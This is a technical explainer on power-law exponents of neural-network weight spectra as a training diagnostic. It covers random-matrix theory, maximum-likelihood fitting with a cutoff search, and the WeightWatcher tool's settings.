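# Power-law exponents of neural-network weight spectra as a training diagnostic

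## From a weight matrix to a power-law tail

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Most layers multiply the numbers they receive by a weight matrix, a large grid of numbers that training adjusts until the network does its task well. The power-law exponent of a layer's weight spectrum, usually written alpha, describes how quickly the largest eigenvalues associated with the matrix become rarer as their size increases. Some researchers and engineers read alpha as a sign of how well training has worked in the layer. They can compute it from the weights alone, which is convenient because many organisations release a model's weights but not its data.

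The practice goes back to Charles Martin, of the San Francisco firm Calculation Consulting, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at Berkeley. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they studied the eigenvalues of layers from well-known image classifiers and found long upper tails in nearly every large, modern network they examined. They proposed that training itself regularises a network (roughly, restrains it from merely memorising its examples) and that this produces the tails. They called the theory heavy-tailed self-regularisation, or HT-SR. They and their collaborators have since produced much of the evidence for it, along with WeightWatcher, the software most people use to compute alpha.

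Independent groups have been less convinced. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) concluded that most of the tails they studied are not power laws. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) rejected the link between alpha and model quality altogether. Both sides start from the same few mathematical objects.

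### The eigenvalues of one layer

Take a layer whose weight matrix W has N rows and M columns, with N at least M (if the matrix is wider than it is tall, transpose it). The weight correlation matrix is

$$X = \frac{1}{N} W^T W,$$

an M by M matrix. Each entry of X is the dot product of two columns of W, divided by N, so it measures how far two columns point the same way. Strictly, a correlation matrix would require subtracting the column means first. Martin and Mahoney skip that step and keep the name. Some papers also leave out the 1/N.

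An eigenvector of X is a direction that X stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue, lambda, is the stretch factor. X has M eigenvalues, all non-negative. Each is 1/N times the square of a singular value of W, and the singular values are the stretch factors of W itself.

A small example, with N = 3 and M = 2:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^T W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

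The eigenvalues of the second matrix are 7 and 3, and the singular values of W are their square roots, about 2.65 and 1.73. Dividing the eigenvalues by N = 3 gives 2.33 and 1. Before this division, the eigenvalues sum to 10, which equals the sum of the squared entries of W, as it does for any W. The eigenvalues therefore show whether the total squared size of the weights is spread evenly across directions or concentrated in a few.

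A real layer has hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues. Their distribution is called the empirical spectral density (ESD), and in practice it is a histogram. One layer of LeNet5, a 1990s digit recogniser that Martin and Mahoney retrained, has a 2450 by 500 weight matrix, so its ESD is a histogram of 500 eigenvalues.

### What noise alone produces

Before training, software fills W with random numbers, each drawn independently from a distribution with finite variance. Random matrix theory predicts the ESD of such a matrix. The prediction depends on only two quantities: the variance of the entries, sigma squared, and the aspect ratio Q = N/M. For a large matrix the density of the eigenvalues of X approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law,

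$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{Q}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda^+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda^-)}}{\lambda} \quad \text{for } \lambda^- \le \lambda \le \lambda^+,$$

and is zero outside that range. The two edges are

$$\lambda^{\pm} = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)^2.$$

For Q = 2 and unit variance, 1/√Q is about 0.707, so the upper edge is 1.707 squared, or about 2.91, and the lower edge is 0.293 squared, or about 0.086. For a 1000 by 500 matrix of pure noise, X therefore has 500 eigenvalues with an average of 1 and almost none above 2.91. The eigenvalues range from 0 to 4 for a square matrix (Q = 1) and from 0.25 to 2.25 for a taller one with Q = 4. These figures assume that X includes the factor 1/N; without it, both edges are N times larger.

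The upper edge is sharp even at finite size. According to Martin and Mahoney, the largest eigenvalue deviates from it by an amount that shrinks as M^(−2/3), or about 0.02 in the layers they study. An eigenvalue well beyond the edge is therefore good evidence that W is no longer independent noise.

Training produces eigenvalues above the Marchenko–Pastur range because each update changes many weights together, in patterns that reflect the data, so the entries stop being independent. Martin and Mahoney describe the trained matrix as the sum of a random matrix, left over from initialization, and a structured signal. If the signal is weak, most of the spectrum keeps its Marchenko–Pastur shape and a few eigenvalues lie above it. The many small and middling eigenvalues are called the bulk, and the largest are called the tail.

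Thamm and colleagues show this in a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained to classify small colour images. Before training, the singular values of a 512 by 512 layer match the Marchenko–Pastur law with no fitted parameters. After training, the bulk still follows a Marchenko–Pastur curve with similar parameters if the upper edge and variance are fitted to the data, but the layer also has some larger singular values that the random matrix lacks. Martin and Mahoney find much the same in a layer of the same size. Its largest eigenvalue is about 3.2 before training (the edge for a square matrix is four times the variance, so the variance is about 0.8 on their scale) and about 7.2 afterwards. In the LeNet5 layer, the bulk ends near 3.5, while separate outliers reach as far as 25.

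Larger networks can depart much more from the Marchenko–Pastur law. Martin and Mahoney could not fit it to the spectrum of a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, even when they adjusted both Q and the variance. They found no visible boundary between the bulk and the tail. Spectra like this one led them to use power laws.

### Power-law densities and straight lines

A power-law density above a cutoff, lambda-min, has the form

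$$p(\lambda) = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\lambda_{\min}} \left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda \ge \lambda_{\min},\ \alpha > 1.$$

The factor in front only makes the total probability equal to one. The survival function, meaning the share of tail eigenvalues larger than a given lambda, follows by integration:

$$S(\lambda) = \left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha - 1)}.$$

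Integrating lowers the exponent by one. The fraction of tail eigenvalues above ten times the cutoff is therefore one in ten for alpha = 2, one in a hundred for alpha = 3, and one in a thousand for alpha = 4, so a smaller alpha means a heavier tail. In a layer with 100 tail eigenvalues, about ten would lie above ten times the cutoff if alpha = 2 and about one if alpha = 3, so the estimate of alpha can depend on very few data points.

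When plotted against lambda with both axes logarithmic, the density is a straight line with slope −alpha, and the survival function is a straight line with slope −(alpha − 1). A straight stretch on such a plot is the usual visual cue for a power law. However, *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) points out that other tails, such as log-normal ones, can look just as straight over the range a real matrix covers.

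A finite matrix has a largest eigenvalue, so no real ESD follows a power law indefinitely. Papers call the cut-off distribution a "truncated power law", but they use the term in two ways. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) uses it for an ordinary power law that applies only between lambda-min and the largest eigenvalue. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) also defines an exponentially truncated version, which multiplies the power law by a decaying exponential so that the tail bends downward at the far end. The two fits can give different alphas for the same layer.

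### Converting between exponents

Authors describe the same tail with different exponents. Besides alpha and the survival exponent, they use the tail index, which the Hill estimator estimates from the slope of the survival function on logarithmic axes. The tail index therefore equals alpha − 1. Singular values have a different exponent from eigenvalues, because squaring a variable changes its exponent.

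The last exponent, mu, describes the individual entries of a matrix. Physicists in the 1990s studied random matrices whose entries have power-law tails, with a density falling as x to the power −(1 + mu). *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019), a short version of their founding paper, sorts spectra into classes by mu. For mu between 0 and 4, the theory gives alpha = 1 + mu/2. A rough argument explains the half. One enormous entry w produces an eigenvalue of about w squared (ignoring the 1/N). The chance that an entry exceeds x falls as x to the power −mu, so the chance that its square exceeds lambda falls as lambda to the power −mu/2. Adding one to this survival exponent, mu/2, gives alpha.

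| Quantity | In terms of alpha | alpha = 1.5 | alpha = 2 | alpha = 3 | alpha = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival exponent of the eigenvalues | alpha − 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hill tail index of the eigenvalues | alpha − 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Density exponent of the singular values | 2 × alpha − 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| mu, in the random-matrix model | 2 × (alpha − 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 (boundary) | none |

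The bottom row stops at alpha = 3 because above mu = 4 the entries' tails are too light to affect the spectrum of a very large matrix, which returns to Marchenko–Pastur. Even below mu = 4, converting between alpha and mu is unreliable for matrices of realistic size. Martin and Mahoney generated matrices with known mu and fitted alpha to their spectra. The fits matched the formula well for mu below 2 but deviated substantially between 2 and 4. For AlexNet's final layer, they fitted an alpha of 3.02, which corresponds to a mu of about 4 under the formula, but they estimated mu at 2.5 or less after allowing for finite size.

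Some published papers misstate these formulas. Mason-Williams and colleagues give the standard estimator of alpha as n divided by the sum of ln(lambda/lambda-min) over the n tail eigenvalues, but that expression estimates the survival exponent, which is alpha − 1. (Their measurements come from WeightWatcher, so the error does not affect their results.) Martin and colleagues write the density once as lambda to the power −alpha and once, a page or two later, without the minus sign. Confusing alpha with the survival exponent matters because HT-SR treats an alpha of 2 as close to ideal, while a layer with a survival exponent of 2 has an alpha of 3.

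### A heavy-tailed spectrum without heavy-tailed entries

Mu describes a weight matrix's entries, while alpha describes its eigenvalues. A trained layer with a long spectral tail usually does not contain a few gigantic weights. Hodgkinson and colleagues list the known mechanisms that could produce power-law spectra and compare them with observations of trained weight matrices, in which the spectrum has a heavy tail but the entries do not. Independent heavy-tailed entries do not match these observations, since they would produce power laws in both the entries and the spectrum. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) includes the absence of strongly heavy-tailed entries in its theory, according to which the tail should come from correlations among the weights.

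A weight matrix can have a power-law spectrum even when its entries have light tails. One way to construct such a matrix is to place M singular values, whose squares follow any chosen power law, on the diagonal of a matrix Σ and multiply by random rotations on either side, W = UΣVᵀ. The rotations do not change the singular values, so W has the chosen spectrum. But each entry of W is a sum of many small contributions from all the singular values, so the entries have light tails, and their distribution is close to a bell curve unless one singular value is much larger than the rest. Mason-Williams and colleagues use matrices of this kind to train networks while holding alpha fixed. The random-matrix model that Hodgkinson and colleagues propose for trained networks also produces heavy-tailed spectra without requiring heavy-tailed entries.

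Randomly shuffling the entries of a layer's weight matrix W and recomputing the eigenvalues is a simple way to check where the tail comes from. The shuffle keeps every entry but destroys any pattern among them. A tail that came from the pattern disappears, leaving something close to the Marchenko–Pastur shape, while a tail that came from a few huge weights remains. An outlying eigenvalue that survives the shuffle is called a correlation trap in this literature.

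So the classes from physics used in HT-SR are an analogy. Martin and Mahoney state that they use a matrix with heavy-tailed random entries as a stand-in for a strongly correlated one, and that a heavy-tailed ESD does not imply heavy-tailed weights.

### Rescaling the weights

Multiplying every entry of W by a positive constant b multiplies every eigenvalue of X by b squared, along with the cutoff if it is chosen from the data. Alpha depends only on the ratios lambda/lambda-min, which stay the same, so alpha does not change. On logarithmic axes, the plot shifts sideways and its slope stays the same. For the same reason, including the 1/N in X does not affect alpha, but it does affect comparisons with the Marchenko–Pastur edges and any measure of a matrix's size.

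This is useful because the size of a layer's weights can be close to meaningless. Mason-Williams and colleagues consider a network of two layers joined by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying the first weight matrix by a positive number b and dividing the second by b leaves every output of the network unchanged. But it multiplies the largest eigenvalue of the first layer by b squared, so that eigenvalue can be made as large or as small as one likes. They dismiss size-based metrics of layer quality for this reason and focus their criticism on alpha, which this rescaling does not change.

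Weighted alpha multiplies each layer's alpha by the logarithm of that layer's largest eigenvalue, then averages over layers. In the two-layer example, this average shifts by log b times the difference between the two alphas, so it is stable only if the layers have equal exponents. Mason-Williams and colleagues write that averaging over layers makes none of the size-based metrics stable. That claim is too strong, because the two layers' shifts cancel when the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue is averaged on its own.

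Scale differences of this sort also occur naturally. In OpenAI's first GPT language model, Martin and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue was roughly 10 to 100 in most layers but around 100,000 in the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors and lacks the normalisation the other layers have.

### Convolutional layers

The weights of a convolutional layer in an image network form a four-dimensional array rather than the matrix assumed so far. The layer slides a small window, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image, and each position inside the window has its own matrix linking input channels to output channels. Eigenvalues can be computed from this array in more than one way.

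Suppose the window is 3 by 3, with 64 input and 128 output channels. Cutting the array into nine 128 by 64 matrices, one for each position, gives nine spectra of 64 eigenvalues each. Stacking the nine gives a single 1152 by 64 matrix with 64 eigenvalues. A third method applies a Fourier transform first. Martin and colleagues consider this method mathematically sound but computationally demanding, and they consider stacking ambiguous. They chose the nine slices because they had thousands of matrices to process and slicing was fastest and easiest to reproduce. Thamm and colleagues reshape the array into one rectangle.

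The choice affects the ESD even if the layer is pure noise. Each slice has Q = 2, so with unit variance its eigenvalues run from 0.086 to 2.91. The stacked matrix has Q = 18 and its eigenvalues run only from about 0.58 to 1.53.

WeightWatcher's 0.2 versions fitted each slice separately. From version 0.4 on, it pools the eigenvalues of all slices into one ESD, which in the example gives a single list of 576 eigenvalues. The old method is still available as an option, and according to WeightWatcher's instructions, users should switch it on to reproduce the results of Martin, Peng and Mahoney. Alphas for convolutional layers from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

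### What WeightWatcher takes in and returns

Martin's firm publishes WeightWatcher, a free Python package. The package's pepy.tech page shows about 600,000 downloads, including those by automated systems. The latest version listed there is 0.7.7, from February 2026.

WeightWatcher needs only a model in a common format (PyTorch, Keras or Hugging Face). Its project page, *Diagnostic Tool for Deep Neural Networks*, describes two outputs. The first is a table with one row per layer, containing alpha, measures of size such as the largest eigenvalue, and D, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. D is the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions, so it indicates how well the power law fits. The second output is a summary that averages these figures over the layers. The sample on the page has an average alpha of 3.06 and a weighted alpha of 2.78. By default the tool skips layers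 with fewer than 50 eigenvalues, on the grounds that a power-law fit to so few points makes little sense. More recent releases can also analyse the small add-on matrices that LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method, attaches to an existing model.

Users can also request the shuffled comparison, plots of each ESD, or a truncated fit instead of the plain power law. Most published alphas come from the plain fit, which uses maximum likelihood and the cutoff that gives the smallest D.

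## Maximum likelihood with a cutoff chosen by goodness of fit

To fit a power law to a layer's tail, WeightWatcher must estimate both the cutoff and alpha. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) proposed the usual statistical method, which applies to power laws of any origin, and tested it on 24 data sets that other researchers had linked to power laws. *powerlaw* (Alstott, Bullmore and Plenz, 2013) implemented the method in a free Python package, which Martin and Mahoney used to estimate the exponents in their 2018 study. In November 2026 Martin still described the same method as the one WeightWatcher uses.

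Once the cutoff is known, alpha can be calculated with a short formula. The cutoff has to be found by a search, which causes most of the instability in alpha.

### Alpha for a known cutoff

Suppose n of a layer's eigenvalues lie at or above the cutoff. For any candidate alpha, the power-law formula assigns a density to each of these eigenvalues, and the product of the n densities is the likelihood of that alpha. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the alpha that makes the product largest. The logarithm of the product peaks at the same place and is easier to handle:

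$$\ln L(\alpha) = n\ln(\alpha-1) - n\ln\lambda_{\min} - \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_{\min}}.$$

The slope of this function is n/(α − 1) minus the sum of the log ratios. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

Alpha is one plus the reciprocal of the average log ratio of the tail eigenvalues to the cutoff. At an alpha of 2, the average log ratio is 1, so the geometric mean of the tail eigenvalues is 2.72 times the cutoff. It is 1.65 times the cutoff at an alpha of 3 and 1.40 times at an alpha of 4. The Hill estimator uses essentially the same formula but picks the cutoff differently.

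The standard error depends on how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. The second derivative is −n/(α − 1)², and for large n the variance of the estimate approaches the reciprocal of its absolute value, so

$$\sigma \approx \frac{\hat\alpha - 1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Clauset and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 simulated values with a true alpha of 2.5 and recovered 2.50, with a standard error of 0.02. A layer usually has far fewer values to fit. With 100 tail eigenvalues and the same alpha, the standard error is 0.15, and with 25 it is 0.30.

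Take a toy layer with the eigenvalues 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8. (WeightWatcher would skip a layer this small.) A cutoff of 2 keeps nine of them. Dividing each by 2 and taking logarithms gives

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{9}{1.792+1.386+1.099+0.916+0.693+0.405+0.223+0.095+0} = 1 + \frac{9}{6.61} = 2.36,$$

with a standard error of 1.36/√9, or 0.45. A cutoff of 4 keeps only five eigenvalues:

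$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{5}{1.099+0.693+0.405+0.223+0} = 1 + \frac{5}{2.42} = 3.07,$$

with a standard error of 2.07/√5, or 0.92. On the HT-SR reading, a layer at 2.36 is close to ideal and a layer at 3.07 noticeably less so. Here the same ten numbers produce both.

The standard error is probably too small for real layers. Its derivation assumes independent draws, but the eigenvalues of a matrix are not independent. It also assumes a cutoff fixed in advance, whereas WeightWatcher chooses the cutoff from the same data.

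The estimate is also biased slightly upward. The documentation of plfit, another Python version of the recipe, gives a correction equivalent to multiplying alpha − 1 by (n − 1)/n. In the toy layer, this lowers 2.36 to 2.21 and 3.07 to 2.65. The bias soon becomes negligible with more data. Clauset and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 50 points and report that estimates are then accurate to about 1%. The 1% can only refer to the bias, because the standard error at 50 points and an alpha of 2.5 is 0.21, or 8%.

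### An upper limit at the largest eigenvalue

The formula assumes a tail that continues to infinity. Martin and Mahoney set an upper limit at the layer's largest eigenvalue in their 2018 fits, and Martin and colleagues describe the fits they made with WeightWatcher 0.2.7 in the same way. If the fit takes the limit fully into account, the density must integrate to one between the cutoff and the largest eigenvalue, lambda-max:

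$$p(\lambda) = \frac{\alpha-1}{\lambda_{\min}}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}\frac{1}{1-(\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min})^{-(\alpha-1)}}.$$

Maximising the likelihood then leads to the condition

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1} - \frac{\ln(\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min})}{(\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min})^{\alpha-1}-1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

which has no closed solution, so software has to solve it numerically. Without the second term on the left, it is the earlier formula again. Because that term is positive, the limit always lowers alpha. Under an unlimited power law some eigenvalues could land above the largest one observed, and their absence pushes the estimate towards a steeper tail. With the limit in place, their absence carries no information.

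The effect on the toy layer is large. At a cutoff of 2, alpha drops from 2.36 to 1.62 and its standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.66. At a cutoff of 4, alpha drops from 3.07 to 1.65. The two cutoffs now give nearly the same alpha, but the estimate at a cutoff of 4 has a standard error of 1.43, so the agreement could easily be due to chance.

The limit hardly matters in a long tail. Suppose a layer has 1,000 tail eigenvalues, alpha is 2.30 without the limit, and the fitted survival function equals 1/1000 at the largest eigenvalue. Adding the limit lowers alpha to 2.29. If the layer instead has 100 tail eigenvalues and the fitted survival function equals 1/100 at the largest, adding the limit lowers alpha from 2.30 to 2.23.

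However, setting an upper limit in the powerlaw package does not by itself produce this calculation. In version 1.5 of *powerlaw.py*, the fitted density stops at the limit only if a separate option, `pdf_ends_at_xmax`, is on, and it is off by default. With the option off, the limit does not change alpha at any given cutoff, but the code still rescales the fitted cumulative distribution to reach one at the limit. This changes D and can therefore change which cutoff is chosen. In the toy layer with a cutoff of 2, the limit raises D from 0.17 to 0.23 while alpha stays at 2.36. Two papers that both report an upper limit at lambda-max may thus have used different calculations.

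The largest eigenvalue is also a debatable choice of upper limit. Alstott and colleagues mean a bound that the user knows from the subject matter, such as the speed of light for a distribution of speeds, or the edge of the recorded patch of brain tissue. Lambda-max is only the largest value observed. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) lists as a drawback of Clauset and colleagues' method that it only fits tails with no upper limit.

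### The search for the cutoff

Setting the cutoff too low mixes part of the bulk into the fit and biases alpha, which is usually worse than setting it too high and losing good data. Clauset and colleagues simulated 5,000 data sets of 2,500 values each, with an exact power law above 100 and an exponential below, and computed alpha for a range of assumed cutoffs. The average estimate was right at a cutoff of 100, and its error grew quickly at lower cutoffs but only slowly at higher ones.

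A low cutoff can shift the estimate substantially. Alstott and colleagues fitted the number of people affected by each of a series of American power cuts. With a cutoff of 1, alpha was 1.22 and D was 0.376. With the cutoff of 230 found by automatic search, alpha was 2.27 and D was 0.061. The second estimate's standard error of 0.167 implies that only about 58 events remained in the tail.

The likelihood cannot pick the cutoff, because each candidate leaves a different set of data and the resulting likelihoods are not comparable. Clauset and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D, which they compute separately for each candidate tail. The search goes as follows:

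1. Sort the positive eigenvalues and take every distinct value except the largest as a candidate cutoff.
2. For each candidate, discard the eigenvalues below it and compute alpha from the rest.
3. Compute D for the fit to the remaining eigenvalues.
4. Keep the candidate with the smallest D, along with its alpha.

The powerlaw code excludes the largest eigenvalue as a possible cutoff so that every candidate tail has at least two points. If two cutoffs tie for the best fit, it keeps the lower one.

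For the toy layer with a cutoff of 2, the fitted share of the tail at or above lambda is (lambda/2) to the power −1.36. Comparing it with the observed share gives:

| Eigenvalue | Observed share at or above | Fitted share at or above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 2.2 | 0.889 | 0.878 | 0.011 |
| 2.5 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.576 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.389 | 0.166 |
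| 5 | 0.444 | 0.287 | 0.157 |
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.224 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0.222 | 0.151 | 0.071 |
| 12 | 0.111 | 0.087 | 0.024 |

The largest gap is at 4, so D is about 0.17. The textbook definition of D also requires a comparison just past each eigenvalue, because the observed share drops by 1/9 there, but none of those gaps is larger than 0.11.

With a cutoff of 4, the fitted shares at 5, 6, 8 and 12 are 0.631, 0.433, 0.239 and 0.103, and the observed shares are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The largest gap among these points is 0.169, at 5. But just past the cutoff, the observed share is already 0.8 while the fitted share is still 1, so the textbook D is 0.20.

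That first step matters more than it may seem. When the cutoff is itself a data point, the textbook D can never be smaller than 1/n, which penalises short tails. The powerlaw code makes the observed distribution start at zero at the cutoff, and this removes the first step from the comparison. Its D for a cutoff of 4 is therefore 0.17. Here is the whole search on both definitions, with no upper limit:

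| Cutoff | Eigenvalues kept | Alpha | Standard error | D, textbook | D, as powerlaw counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 10 | 2.32 | 0.42 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| 2.0 | 9 | 2.36 | 0.45 | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| 2.2 | 8 | 2.37 | 0.48 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| 2.5 | 7 | 2.41 | 0.53 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.55 | 0.63 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.07 | 0.92 | 0.200 | 0.169 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.62 | 1.31 | 0.250 | 0.208 |
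| 6 | 3 | 4.06 | 1.77 | 0.333 | 0.252 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.93 | 3.49 | 0.500 | 0.365 |

Both definitions give a cutoff of 1.8, so the search keeps all ten eigenvalues and returns an alpha of 2.32. Alpha rises steadily with the cutoff because the largest eigenvalues thin out faster than a power law fitted to all ten predicts. With only ten points, this pattern could be noise.

### What the smallest D optimises

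The search finds the stretch of spectrum closest to a power law, as measured by the distance D. This distance mostly reflects the region just above the cutoff, where most of the points lie. At the far end both cumulative distributions approach one, so the gap between them is small whatever the largest eigenvalues are. Clauset and colleagues regard the sensitivity near the cutoff as an advantage, because it helps to locate where the power law starts. It suits HT-SR less well, because the theory mainly concerns the largest eigenvalues, which have little influence on D.

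Clauset and colleagues tried other measures of distance. A reweighted version of D and the related Kuiper statistic gave very similar cutoffs. The Anderson–Darling statistic, which gives the extremes more weight, set the cutoff too high by a factor of ten or more.

The rule has no explicit preference for keeping more eigenvalues. If the spectrum really follows a power law, the rule still tends to select longer tails, because sampling noise in D shrinks roughly as 1/√n. If the spectrum is curved, the fit worsens as the cutoff moves down, and a short stretch near the top may have the smallest D. According to WeightWatcher's instructions, when a layer's tail does not fit a single power law, alpha sometimes describes only the last part of the tail and comes out too large. The instructions recommend checking on the plot that the cutoff is low enough for the fit to cover a reasonable part of the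 tail.

In powerlaw, a two-point tail always has a D of 0.365, whatever the two eigenvalues are, so it will rarely have a lower D than a longer tail. Tails of ten or twenty points can still be selected because their D is not fixed in this way.

The selected cutoff can also jump between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). In the last column of the table, D has a second low point at a cutoff of 4, where it is only slightly larger than at 1.8. Suppose that a later checkpoint has the same five largest eigenvalues, but the five smaller ones have changed from 3, 2.5, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8 to 2.5, 2.2, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. D, as computed by powerlaw, rises to 0.175 for a cutoff of 1.8 and remains 0.169 for a cutoff of 4. The search therefore switches to 4, and alpha rises from 2.32 to 3.07, although the five largest eigenvalues have not changed. With the cutoff kept at 1.8, alpha would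 have risen only to 2.41.

Someone who plots alpha over the course of training could easily mistake such a switch for a real change in the layer. Plotting the cutoff next to alpha would reveal the switch. It also helps to look at all the candidate cutoffs, not just the chosen one. According to the documentation of agpy, a code library that includes a copy of plfit, several local minima in D suggest that a broken power law or a different function may fit the data better. A broken power law has one exponent up to some point and another beyond it. WeightWatcher can plot alpha against the candidate cutoffs for this kind of inspection. The plot was added in version 0.6.4.1, according to the WeightWatcher changelog republished by the security firm Safety.

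The reliability of the cutoff search depends mainly on the number of eigenvalues in the tail. In their simulations, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 points in the power-law part to estimate the cutoff well. They deliberately made the cutoff hard to find by keeping the slope of the density continuous there, so a spectrum with a visible break should need fewer points. Still, the LeNet5 layer from the 2018 study has only 500 eigenvalues, and a layer with 1,000 would have 1,000 points in the tail only if its whole spectrum followed a power law.

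Alpha seems to be more robust than the cutoff. plfit's *Power-law Distribution Fitting* describes the fitter as very effective at recovering the correct alpha but "not as good" at recovering the cutoff. However, the tests used data with a true power-law tail, where a moderate error in the cutoff has little effect on alpha. They are weaker evidence that alpha is reliable for a spectrum that bends.

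Clauset and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for an error estimate that includes the cutoff search. One resamples the same number of eigenvalues with replacement and repeats the whole search. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of the resulting alphas measures the uncertainty from both the formula and the choice of cutoff. This is still approximate for eigenvalues, since resampling them individually also assumes independence, but it should at least reveal a fit that keeps switching between two cutoffs.

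### AlexNet and the other early fits

Martin and Mahoney's 2018 results for AlexNet are the best-known early output of the method. They fitted its three dense layers, meaning the layers in which every input connects to every output:

| AlexNet layer | Eigenvalues | Alpha | D | Smallest possible standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dense layer | 4,096 | 2.29 | 0.0527 | 0.02 |
| Second dense layer | 4,096 | 2.25 | 0.0372 | 0.02 |
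| Final layer | 1,000 | 3.02 | 0.0186 | 0.06 |

The last column gives the standard error calculated as if every eigenvalue belonged to the tail. The real standard errors are larger, but Martin and Mahoney's table of fits doesn't include the cutoffs or the number of eigenvalues above them, so the factor is unknown. If only 100 eigenvalues of the first layer lay above the cutoff, its standard error would be 0.13. The difference between the first two layers' exponents could then be due to noise alone, but the final layer's exponent would probably still be distinguishable from theirs.

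D is also hard to interpret without n, the number of eigenvalues in the tail. A value of 0.05 would be unremarkable for a tail of 100 eigenvalues but a clear mismatch for a tail of several thousand, so one cannot rank the three fits by D alone. The AlexNet layers have both the largest and the smallest D among the image-classifier layers in the table.

Those other layers come from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The dense layers of the VGG networks mostly have alphas between 2.0 and 3.0, and the final layers of the ResNet and DenseNet families have alphas between 3.3 and 3.6. The lowest value in the table is 1.95, and InceptionV3 has the two highest, 4.48 and 5.26. Martin and Mahoney attribute its anomalously large value to a dip in the spectrum, which has two humps where the other networks have one. A single power law describes such a spectrum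 poorly.

They also fitted 82 layers from AllenNLP, a library of language-processing models. Across these and 24 of the ImageNet layers, they report that more than 80% of the alphas lie between 2 and 4 and nearly all the rest are below 6. This clustering is one of the main observations behind HT-SR. It shows that the recipe gives broadly similar numbers across quite different networks, but it is weaker evidence that the tails are power laws, because the formula gives an alpha for any set of positive numbers. In 2018 Martin and Mahoney looked for a straight stretch on a logarithmic histogram before fitting, and warned that skipping this check could lead to spurious exponents. They considered the estimator dependable only over a limited range of alpha, and compared each power law with a few alternative distributions.

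### Settings that change the fit

Some choices are set in WeightWatcher and others in powerlaw, the fitting package it uses. The table lists the ones that can change alpha, based on WeightWatcher's instructions for version 0.7.5.5, its changelog and the source code of powerlaw 1.5.

| Setting | Program | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `min_evals` | WeightWatcher | 50 | Skips layers with fewer eigenvalues |
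| `max_evals` | WeightWatcher | none | Sets a maximum size for the matrices to analyse, mainly for quick debugging |
| `fit` | WeightWatcher | `PL` | `TPL` and `E_TPL` replace the plain power law with a truncated or extended truncated one |
| `fix_fingers='clip_xmax'` | WeightWatcher | optional | Removes a few of the largest eigenvalues before the final fit |
| `xmin` | powerlaw | search all values | Accepts a fixed cutoff or a range for the search |
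| `xmax` | powerlaw | none | Ignores data above the limit and rescales the fitted distribution |
| `sigma_threshold` | powerlaw | none | Rules out cutoffs whose alpha has too large a standard error |
| `parameter_range` | powerlaw | none | Rules out cutoffs whose alpha or standard error falls outside a given range |

WeightWatcher's threshold of 50 eigenvalues is less strict than Clauset and colleagues' advice to have about 50 points, because their advice refers to the points in the fit, while WeightWatcher counts all of the layer's eigenvalues. A layer with 60 eigenvalues therefore passes even if the search then keeps only 12. The threshold applies to the `analyze` command, which makes the fits. The `describe` command, which only lists the layers, has a default of zero, so it can list small layers for which `analyze` gives no alpha.

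The most direct way to avoid very short tails is to limit the cutoff. When Alstott and colleagues restricted the search on the power-cut data to the range from 250 to 300, it chose 272 instead of the 230 chosen by the unrestricted search. The `sigma_threshold` setting can also exclude short tails, because they have large standard errors. In the toy layer, a threshold of 0.5 would exclude the cutoff of 4, and the jump between the two checkpoints would not occur. If no candidate meets the threshold, the code prints a warning and uses the one with the smallest D overall.

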